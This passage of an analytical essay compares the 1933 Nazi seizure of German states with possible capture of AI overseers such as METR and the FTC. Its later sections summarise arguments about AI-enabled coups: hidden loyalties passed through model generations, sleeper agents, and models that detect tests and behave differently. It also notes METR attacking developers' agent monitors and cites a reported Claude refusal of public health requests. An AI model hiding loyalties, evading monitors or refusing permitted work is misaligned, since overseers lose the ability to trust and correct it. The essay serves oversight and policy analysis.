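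On 25 September the Washington court ruled the other way on the second designation, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for seeing a security risk in Claude (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). He took seriously the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation, and he rejected the claim of retaliation (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Judge Neomi Rao, who like Katsas was appointed by Trump, joined him (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). Karen LeCraft Henderson, appointed by an earlier Republican president, dissented.

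The majority's concern was reasonable in principle. A refusal in combat could cost lives, and in 2025 a commercial version of Claude had refused some requests from the US public health agency. But the military used a version built for national security work and tested each new model before approving it. If that testing was inadequate, the Pentagon could have improved it or stopped buying from Anthropic, without using a label that Congress had designed with foreign saboteurs in mind.

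Hegseth also made a democratic argument, writing that the commander-in-chief and the American people should decide how the armed forces fight, "not unelected tech executives". Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, made the case more carefully. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thought Lin had underrated the uncertainty created by a vendor that keeps control over lawful military uses. Congress and the courts are better placed than Amodei to set limits on surveillance, but until they do, a supplier's contract may be the only limit.

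Thayer also filed the only non-government brief listed on the court's docket in support of Hegseth. Anthropic's supporters included 149 former judges, former heads of the armed services, technology trade associations, and employees of its rivals OpenAI and Google writing in their personal capacity.

Anthropic asked the full Washington court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. That day, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to rehear the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the full court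 had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

For now, the US government can punish a supplier for restricting the use of its models, but only within limits. Under the 2018 law, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' military work, but Lin's ruling forbids the wider boycott and the government-wide ban. The measures can do damage even if Anthropic wins in court. Anthropic told Lin that the full set would have cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, and every other developer could see that. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. A supplier's limits cannot restrain a government for long if a competitor will sell it a similar model with fewer restrictions.

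### The FTC and the Super Intelligence Force

In mid-October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in a consumer protection investigation that began in the summer. It had asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, CBS News reported. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios. The commission was using its long-standing power over unfair or deceptive business practices. Anthropic told investors that the investigation could be costly and force changes to the design of its models.

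There is a good case for treating this as ordinary accountability. OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems in July, and both companies tell customers that their products are safe. A consumer protection agency should check such promises. A subpoena can also obtain information that an embedded evaluator cannot, because a company has to answer it or persuade a judge to set it aside.

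The case for suspecting political pressure starts with Trump's control of the FTC. He has removed its two Democrats and can dismiss any other member. Lin had also found only weeks earlier that his administration unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic, one of the companies involved. A president who wanted to pressure Anthropic again could do so through an investigation that looks routine.

The public facts fit the first explanation better. The FTC is also investigating OpenAI, which had accepted the Pentagon's business, and the questions concern real incidents. But outsiders cannot rule out the second explanation. Before 2025 they would have had less reason to wonder about it, because commissioners from the other party could see the files and object in public. The commission's treatment of companies on good terms with the White House would be better evidence than its own statements about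 its motives.

The Super Intelligence Force is harder to judge. According to the Washington Examiner, Trump announced this AI task force on 4 October 2026 and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) reports that in November the Justice Department set up its own task force to coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI and to serve as the department's main link to Clayton's group.

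The many federal agencies that deal with AI need coordination, and an intelligence chief can see threats that the FTC cannot. A link between prosecutors and the White House is more troubling. Since the 1970s, presidents of both parties have generally accepted limits on contact between the White House and the Justice Department about individual cases, so that a president could not easily direct prosecutors at critics. The department has also taken sides on AI regulation by supporting xAI against Minnesota.

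The president's position on regulation has shifted. He said in early November that he did not mind "guardrails", Reuters reported, but on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. A force that answers to him can be only as strict with AI companies as he wants at the time.

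## Where the comparison with 1933 holds and where it fails

Trump gained control of the FTC by dismissing two commissioners and winning a court case, and he set up the Super Intelligence Force by announcing it. No crowds gathered outside ministries, as they had in 1933. The useful comparison is with the steps Hitler's government took and what each one achieved. A government could repeat most of those steps against an AI regulator, while a company could repeat fewer and could not repeat the one that decided the outcome in Munich and Karlsruhe.

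| Step | Germany, 1932–1937 | A government and an AI regulator | A developer and its overseers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent | Papen removes Prussia's ministers and keeps most of his gains in court | Dismissal of the US inspectors general and two FTC commissioners | OpenAI's staff and investors reverse a board decision |
| Pretext | The Reichstag fire | A serious AI incident or a foreign threat | Competition and trade secrets |
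| Control of enforcement | Commissioners take over the state police | Orders to prosecutors, control of budgets | No match |
| Loyal appointees | Reich governors | New agency heads | Partial match: the company picks its evaluators |
| Legal confirmation | The Enabling Act and the coordination laws | A court ruling or a preemption law | A rewritten contract or safety policy |
| Surviving forms | Auditors who go on auditing | An institute that still publishes its tests | An evaluator who keeps a desk but sees less |

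The two right-hand columns mix actual events with possible ones. None of the entries is evidence that anyone plans to capture an AI regulator.

### What a government could do

The two cases are most alike in the precedents they set. Judges found fault with both Papen's coup and the dismissal of the inspectors general but left most of the results standing. Papen's coup also handed the Prussian police to whoever became chancellor next. The power to dismiss FTC commissioners will likewise pass to every later president, including ones who dislike what Trump did with it.

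Hitler's government used the Reichstag fire as a pretext to take power over the states that could have resisted it. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 has so far mostly given overseers a reason to ask for more power. In her House of Commons letter that September, Onwurah asked the British AI minister whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient or whether the government was considering statutory requirements. A government could still exploit such an incident, most plausibly by moving all testing of advanced models into an intelligence agency on grounds of secrecy. There would be reasonable arguments for that move, and the best sign of its purpose would be whether legislators and judges could still see the results.

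Control of the police mattered so much in 1933 because Bavaria's ministers could refuse an order and had armed men to back them. An AI regulator has no armed force, so a minister who wants the British or American testing institute to stop could go straight from the pretext to the appointments, without seizing anything first. The takeover of an AI regulator could therefore be faster than that of a German state, and far less visible.

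The comparison with 1933 holds well for loyal appointees in the United States, now that the law no longer protects most agency heads from being fired. It is weaker where tenure is secure, as in Poland, where Law and Justice backed Marian Banaś to head the state audit office and then could not remove him.

Legal confirmation is the weakest of the parallels involving government. The Reichstag that passed the Enabling Act had lost 81 members to arrest and exclusion, and the SA was outside. The Supreme Court heard both sides of *Trump v. Slaughter* under no such threat, and three justices dissented in public. The two decisions are alike only in that each made an earlier act permanent, and Congress can still transfer or remove the FTC's powers.

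### What a company could do

A developer cannot arrest an inspector or pass a law, but it already possesses what the overseer is supposed to examine, which the Nazis did not in March 1933. Frick had to send a commissioner to Munich to get hold of the police files, while Anthropic could cut off its overseers' access by closing six accounts.

The pretext for capturing an AI oversight body would be commercial, and could be sincere. White refused on commercial grounds to give the House of Commons business committee the full METR report, and called the loss of outside verification a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. Byrne, the committee's chair, told White that this reasoning reinforced concerns that such companies "are prioritising competition with their peers over public safety". The two positions are closer than they sound, because a company can be honest about its trade secrets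 and still put competition ahead of safety.

The comparison holds only partly for appointments. An AI developer chooses its own evaluators but not the head of the FTC. It can also hire people with public roles, as Anthropic did with Matt Clifford, though the agency Clifford chairs does not regulate AI companies.

A company does not need a law to confirm what it does to its overseers, because hardly anything about them rests on law. Anthropic says it has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. That is a promise to the government, which can lose interest in it.

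A company acting alone therefore cannot carry out anything like the takeover of Bavaria, but it could come closer with a government's help. In 2026 the Justice Department backed xAI's challenge to a state AI law while the Pentagon was trying to punish Anthropic, so the federal government has already both helped and opposed AI developers. A developer allied with the White House would gain prosecutors, a way to preempt state laws and influence over appointments, which would close most of the gaps in the right-hand column of the table.

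### Scoring the Munich auditors and METR

The scores below test the last row of the table, on forms that survive, more closely by comparing the Munich branch of the Reich audit court, which opened on 1 April 1937, with METR's team at Anthropic. Both are small groups of specialists who examine a much more powerful body from inside. A score of 2 means that the overseer has a power that the body it examines cannot take away, 1 means that it has the power only in part or only for as long as that body allows, and 0 means that it does not have the power.

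| Power | Munich audit branch, 1937 | METR at Anthropic, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent appointment | 1: the court promoted mostly on ability, but the government chose its president | 1: METR picks its own staff and takes no fee, but Anthropic chose METR |
| Access | 1: ordinary offices, but not the army or the party | 1: very wide, but Anthropic can withdraw it |
| Freedom to report to someone independent | 0: reports stayed inside the government | 1: METR publishes without a veto, but with redactions |
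| Someone obliged to act | 0: the cabinet approved its own accounts | 0: no law requires a response |
| Total out of 8 | 2 | 3 |

The gap is small, one point out of eight, and the scores depend on the scoring rule. The auditors' last score would be 1 if they were auditing a minor farm office that had to obey the budget rules. METR would get a 2 if the access row measured only what the overseer can see today, and not who can end that access. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that METR's team can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors, which is more access than any auditor in Munich had to Himmler's office.

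The difference in reporting matters most, and the history of the Bavarian auditors helps to explain why. King Max Joseph founded their court in 1812, when he needed credit and his lenders wanted reliable accounts. The Bavarian parliament soon tried to use the auditors' findings against the government, and the finance ministry kept the auditors and parliament apart until 1907. According to Heydenreuter, the court was not required to report directly to parliament until the constitution of 1919. That requirement gave the auditors a reader with some power over the ministers, which they lost in 1933.

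METR's rights have grown much faster. METR (2026) published its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. METR staff drafted the summary and Anthropic could review and edit it, though METR signed off on the final version. Six weeks later Anthropic announced the arrangement under which it has no veto. The terms were bound to differ somewhat, because the earlier work was a short pre-release test and the later work was a broad study of risk. But Anthropic made the improvement by its own decision, without a statute or a court case, and could reverse it as quickly.

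METR now has readers who can act on its reports. Byrne read the November assessment, saw how much was missing and asked for the rest. Members of the Bavarian parliament could have done the same in 1930, but by 1937 nobody in Bavaria could.

The two cases also differ in funding. The Munich auditors' salaries came from the government they examined. METR's *Updates* reports commitments of about $71 million over six months in 2026, none of which had to come from a fee for the Anthropic work. Anthropic itself says that evaluators should not depend financially or operationally on the company they examine. METR meets the financial condition more easily than the operational one, since it needs Anthropic's offices, systems and models to do the work. Gyges also objects to personal ties, saying that an accountant who had lived with or dated someone at a firm would normally have to withdraw from its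 audit, and thinks METR would struggle to meet that rule.

The scores do not reflect how hard the question was. A Munich auditor knew what a valid receipt looked like, so the breach was plain when Himmler's office could not produce one for 150,000 marks. The obstacle was entirely political. METR had no such standard. Its staff and Anthropic's researchers were both unsure how to read much of the evidence, which METR said had "multiple plausible interpretations". Bot Mutiny reported that METR put the speed-up at about two but would not have been surprised by a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3. Having all four powers in full would not have helped METR narrow that range very much.

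### New, weak and dependent overseers

In 1933 Bavaria had its own government and police force, and Bavarians still remembered it as a kingdom. The bodies that oversee AI are a few years old, and most have never made a developer do anything it had decided against. It is doubtful whether "capture" is the right word for institutions that never had independence to lose. The auditors of 1937 are a better guide than Held's cabinet, because the danger is that these bodies will be kept busy with useful work that is ignored.

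Being new gives AI evaluators some advantages. They can change their methods within months and do not have to wait for a company's account of itself. METR lists two exercises among its publications, from March and October 2026, in which its staff spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their AI agents. They found new vulnerabilities both times. The Munich auditors could never have gained this kind of knowledge, because they worked from whatever papers an office chose to send.

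Greater access also makes an overseer a more attractive target. METR disclosed in August that someone had stolen a key to its account for public models and that attackers had later probed its infrastructure, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. Companies can cite such incidents as a reason to share less. The concern is reasonable, and an overseer without a security budget will be unable to answer it.

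### Several jurisdictions at once

All 17 German states belonged to one Reich, so one decree reached them all. No single authority could do the same to the bodies that oversee AI. Trump cannot dismiss California's attorney general or a European commissioner, and he has no say over a House of Commons committee. In September 2026 that committee invited four American developers to a hearing on AI security. UK Parliament's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) listed possible questions, including whether safety testing before release should be compulsory and whether they would accept mandatory reporting of serious incidents.

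This is the best reason to expect that nobody could repeat March 1933 with AI oversight, but it is weaker than it looks. The people, computers and documents are mostly in the United States, and Anthropic refused Byrne's request for one of those documents. The EU's strongest sanction is to take a model off its market, which probably has little effect on a model a company uses only internally. Washington could also pressure the companies, for example by forbidding them on security grounds to show certain results to foreign officials.

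Having many overseers helps most when they act together. In 1932 Bavaria and Baden joined Prussia's case against the Reich in the State Court because they saw that the Reich might take over their governments too. In March 1933 each state cabinet protested to Berlin separately, and Frick took over their states within days of one another.

### Overseers that fall behind

An overseer can also fail with its members, powers and honesty intact if its reviews fall behind the technology it oversees. METR's review of the models Anthropic had in mid-July came out on 5 November, 113 days later. By then METR had published evaluations of two newer models, Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. If METR's estimate is right, its eleven weeks at Anthropic saw as much progress as 22 weeks at the earlier rate. For the Mythos 5.1 evaluation, METR had ten business days of access to the model and relied mainly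 on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks.

Oversight has often been late. The Bavarian audit court was years behind in the 1920s, when nobody had captured it. But the 1929 road budget stayed the same while the auditors studied it, whereas an AI system can change during an audit.

The deeper worry is that overseers will stop understanding what they see. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compared six existing arrangements for governing AI, from software that American courts use in sentencing to the voluntary promises of the leading developers. The sentencing software is a trade secret, but it is simple enough that anyone with statistical training could assess it if the vendor had to disclose how it works. Rost argues that disclosure does not solve the problem for the most capable systems, because a model may detect a test and behave differently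 during it. An overseer could then have every document and still not know how the model behaves outside tests.

Rost acknowledges that one person made all the ratings, and that the arrangements for the most capable systems are also the most weakly designed, so six cases cannot show whether capability or poor design is to blame. METR's November assessment is a further case, and it gives some support to each explanation. Everyone complained about the redactions, which were ordinary commercial secrecy that disclosure would cure. But METR had seen what was redacted and was still uncertain. Cotra gives a reason to think that more documents would not remove the uncertainty, since it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught a model to do well on the tests for good behaviour.

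Slowing AI development would help here where stronger legal protection would not. According to White's letter, Amodei has proposed legislation that would set a speed limit on AI that improves itself, so that people stay involved in its development. The proposal is unusual for a company, and it addresses the problem that the four powers do not. It would also require someone able to measure the speed, and METR's range of 1.3 to 3 suggests how disputed that measurement would be.

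### The argument that AI could replace the people a takeover needs

Every step of the takeover in 1933 needed people who could have refused. Hindenburg signed the decree, Blomberg kept the army in barracks, 444 deputies voted for the Enabling Act and thousands of police officers took orders from their new chiefs. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this need. They point out that even dictators have always depended on soldiers, officials and workers, which spreads power through a society. If machines do that work, one person or a small group could take power without winning anyone over. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies.

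They describe three ways this could happen. The simplest is open loyalty, in which a head of state insists, as commander-in-chief, that military robots obey whoever holds that office. In a crisis with a rival country, nobody wants to delay deployment to argue about the wording. The makers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. When the two conflict, some of the robots obey the head of state.

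AI systems could also be secretly loyal. A company's chief executive could replace most of the engineers with AI systems that follow instructions, then tell those systems to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation. That generation could pass the loyalty on to the models it designs, until models that share it run military equipment that has passed every security test. Davidson and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers built "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they have a chance to act on it.

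In the third route, which doesn't require a disloyal AI, a few executives or officials might keep the most capable models for themselves and use them to plan, persuade, break into computer systems or design weapons. They could also use the models to search a constitution for weaknesses. That use, at least, is easy to imagine, because Frick's officials wrote section 2 of the Fire Decree in an afternoon by adapting old drafts.

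The German record only partly supports the premise. People had helped to stop earlier coups by refusing to cooperate. A general strike helped to defeat the coup of March 1920, and police and soldiers stopped Hitler in Munich in 1923. An obedient machine army would have removed both obstacles. But in 1933 hardly anyone whose cooperation Hitler needed withheld it, so robots would have gained him little in Bavaria or Baden. They would have helped him more in the years that followed, when he ruled through Gauleiter who ignored the ministries and through rivals such as Göring and Himmler who took powers from one another. A ruler with loyal machines could do without such people. Davidson and colleagues stress that even the allies who helped in the coup would become replaceable.

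### What the argument assumes

The argument depends on AI that outperforms the best human experts at the skills needed to seize power, including physical work. Davidson and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that such AI was far beyond the systems of the time, but that many researchers thought it plausible within five or ten years. They estimated that by 2030 an AI company could run millions or billions of copies of such a system, if each used computing power as efficiently as a brain. Progress since then has been fast, and METR's findings at Anthropic make the five-year estimate easier to believe. But METR measured well-specified tasks. Holding a hostile city is a different sort of task, and it requires large numbers of reliable robots as well as capable software.

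The argument also depends on a more vulnerable assumption, that governments and armies will have put such systems in charge. Generals would have to accept the robots, legislators would have to pay for them, and engineers would have to leave the question of obedience vague. Any of them could refuse, so a coup using AI would still need human cooperation, but earlier, when the machines are bought. Davidson and colleagues argue persuasively that the people cooperating then would not think they were helping a coup, because they would be trying to keep up with a rival army or save money. Similarly, the German cabinet accepted section 2 after Hitler told it that the clause was only a precaution.

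In the secret version, a chief executive would also need to instruct the AI systems without any colleague, security team or outside evaluator noticing, and the hidden loyalty would have to survive repeated retraining. Nobody has shown that this is possible outside small experiments, but there is no dependable way to rule it out, which is why companies with a large technical lead over their overseers are a concern.

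### The proposed safeguards

Davidson and colleagues want developers to include rules against helping with coups in their contracts with governments and in the documents that govern a model's behavior. They also recommend audits for secret loyalties, security that holds even against senior executives, and sharing the most capable models with several independent groups. They want governments to buy military AI from more than one supplier and ensure that no single person commands enough of it to stage a coup.

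Requiring AI to obey the law would not have stopped Frick. Suppose Baden's police in March 1933 had been machines instructed to obey the law. The commissioner arrived with an order issued under a decree signed by the president, and section 3 of that decree required state officials to obey. The machines would have handed over the ministry, as the policemen did. To refuse, they would have had to conclude that the "reshaping of political conditions" was not a lawful ground for removing a government, a question for the State Court. Unlike human police, they could not have joined the Nazi Party in February or been frightened by the threat of a beating. A workable rule would have to forbid certain results, such as using emergency powers to take over a state's whole government, even when the orders appear lawful.

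Contract rules have already been tested once. Anthropic's two bans on military use of Claude were the kind of term the paper recommends, and the Pentagon responded by declaring the company a supply risk. The paper concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards it proposes, but says that one side cannot remove technically enforced terms of service. Anthropic's bans were not technically enforced, but the Pentagon would have had more reason to object to them if they had been.

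The paper's most hopeful argument is that nobody knows who will end up holding this power, so even strong leaders have an interest in rules that bind everyone. The southern states reasoned the same way when they joined Prussia's case in 1932. The case produced a judgment, but Hitler's government evaded it within five months.

Audits for secret loyalties are probably the most valuable item on the list, but only if someone other than the developer does them. A company cannot audit its own models independently when the suspected plotter is its chief executive.

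### AI that works for the overseers

AI could also make oversight cheaper and more thorough. The senior auditors of the old Bavarian court read reports from other offices and examined a selection of cases in person. An evaluator could use capable AI to read every record and compare what a company tells the public with what its staff write to one another. METR already works this way to some extent. Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

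That detail also shows the difficulty, because the examiner's assistant came from the company under examination. This is harmless for calculating a growth rate, but it would be a poor way to find out whether the company's models have a hidden loyalty, since the model doing the checking might share it. Evaluators could reduce the risk by using models from several developers, which is cheap, and testing each one on cases where they have planted the answer.

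AI helps overseers only if they have models about as good as the ones they are checking, at about the same time. If a developer keeps its best system to itself for six months, outside evaluators have to work with tools that are six months behind. Sharing capable models with outside groups therefore does more for oversight than any of the other safeguards. Better tools still would not oblige anyone to act on what the overseers found.

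### Losing control without a plotter

In the takeovers of 1932 and 1933, someone wanted power and took it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes a loss of control in which no one does this. The paper starts from the observation that economies, governments and cultures serve human needs for two reasons. People steer them deliberately by voting, buying and protesting. These systems also need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences, and institutions that neglect the people they depend on tend to suffer for it.

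If AI does most of the work, people become less necessary, and the second reason weakens. Even if no AI rebels, a company might replace its staff because its competitors have done so, and a government might come to draw its revenue from AI companies instead of wages. Each change can be sensible by itself. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the changes would reinforce one another, because a government that depends on AI revenue is less likely to regulate AI, and because AI would increasingly shape voters' opinions on regulation. People could end up with little influence over their own future and no way to regain it.

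German public finance offers a modest parallel. Erzberger did not take over the states' taxes to help a dictator, and for a decade the change seemed to have little effect. The parallel ends there, because the states kept their police and were taken over by force. The audit court is a closer parallel, since its reports had little influence long before anyone tried to weaken it.

There are good reasons to doubt the more pessimistic conclusion. People would still own the companies and hold the votes, and could use AI to understand and defend their interests better than they do now. Governments have often supported people who do not work, including pensioners and children. Kulveit and colleagues reply that ownership and votes matter only while courts and officials respect them, and that pensioners live among workers and voters whom governments need. The oil states partly support their argument,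 because governments with oil money depend less on their citizens' taxes, but Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Their argument is also hard to test, because they name no event that would show control had been lost.

Gradual disempowerment is a harder problem for overseers than a coup. Safeguards against secret loyalties are designed to find a culprit, so an evaluator who examined every developer and found nothing wrong would still miss gradual disempowerment. The remedies for the two can also conflict. Spreading capable AI among many companies and agencies makes it harder for one of them to seize power, but it also increases the competition that, according to Kulveit and colleagues, pushes people out of the work that gives them influence.
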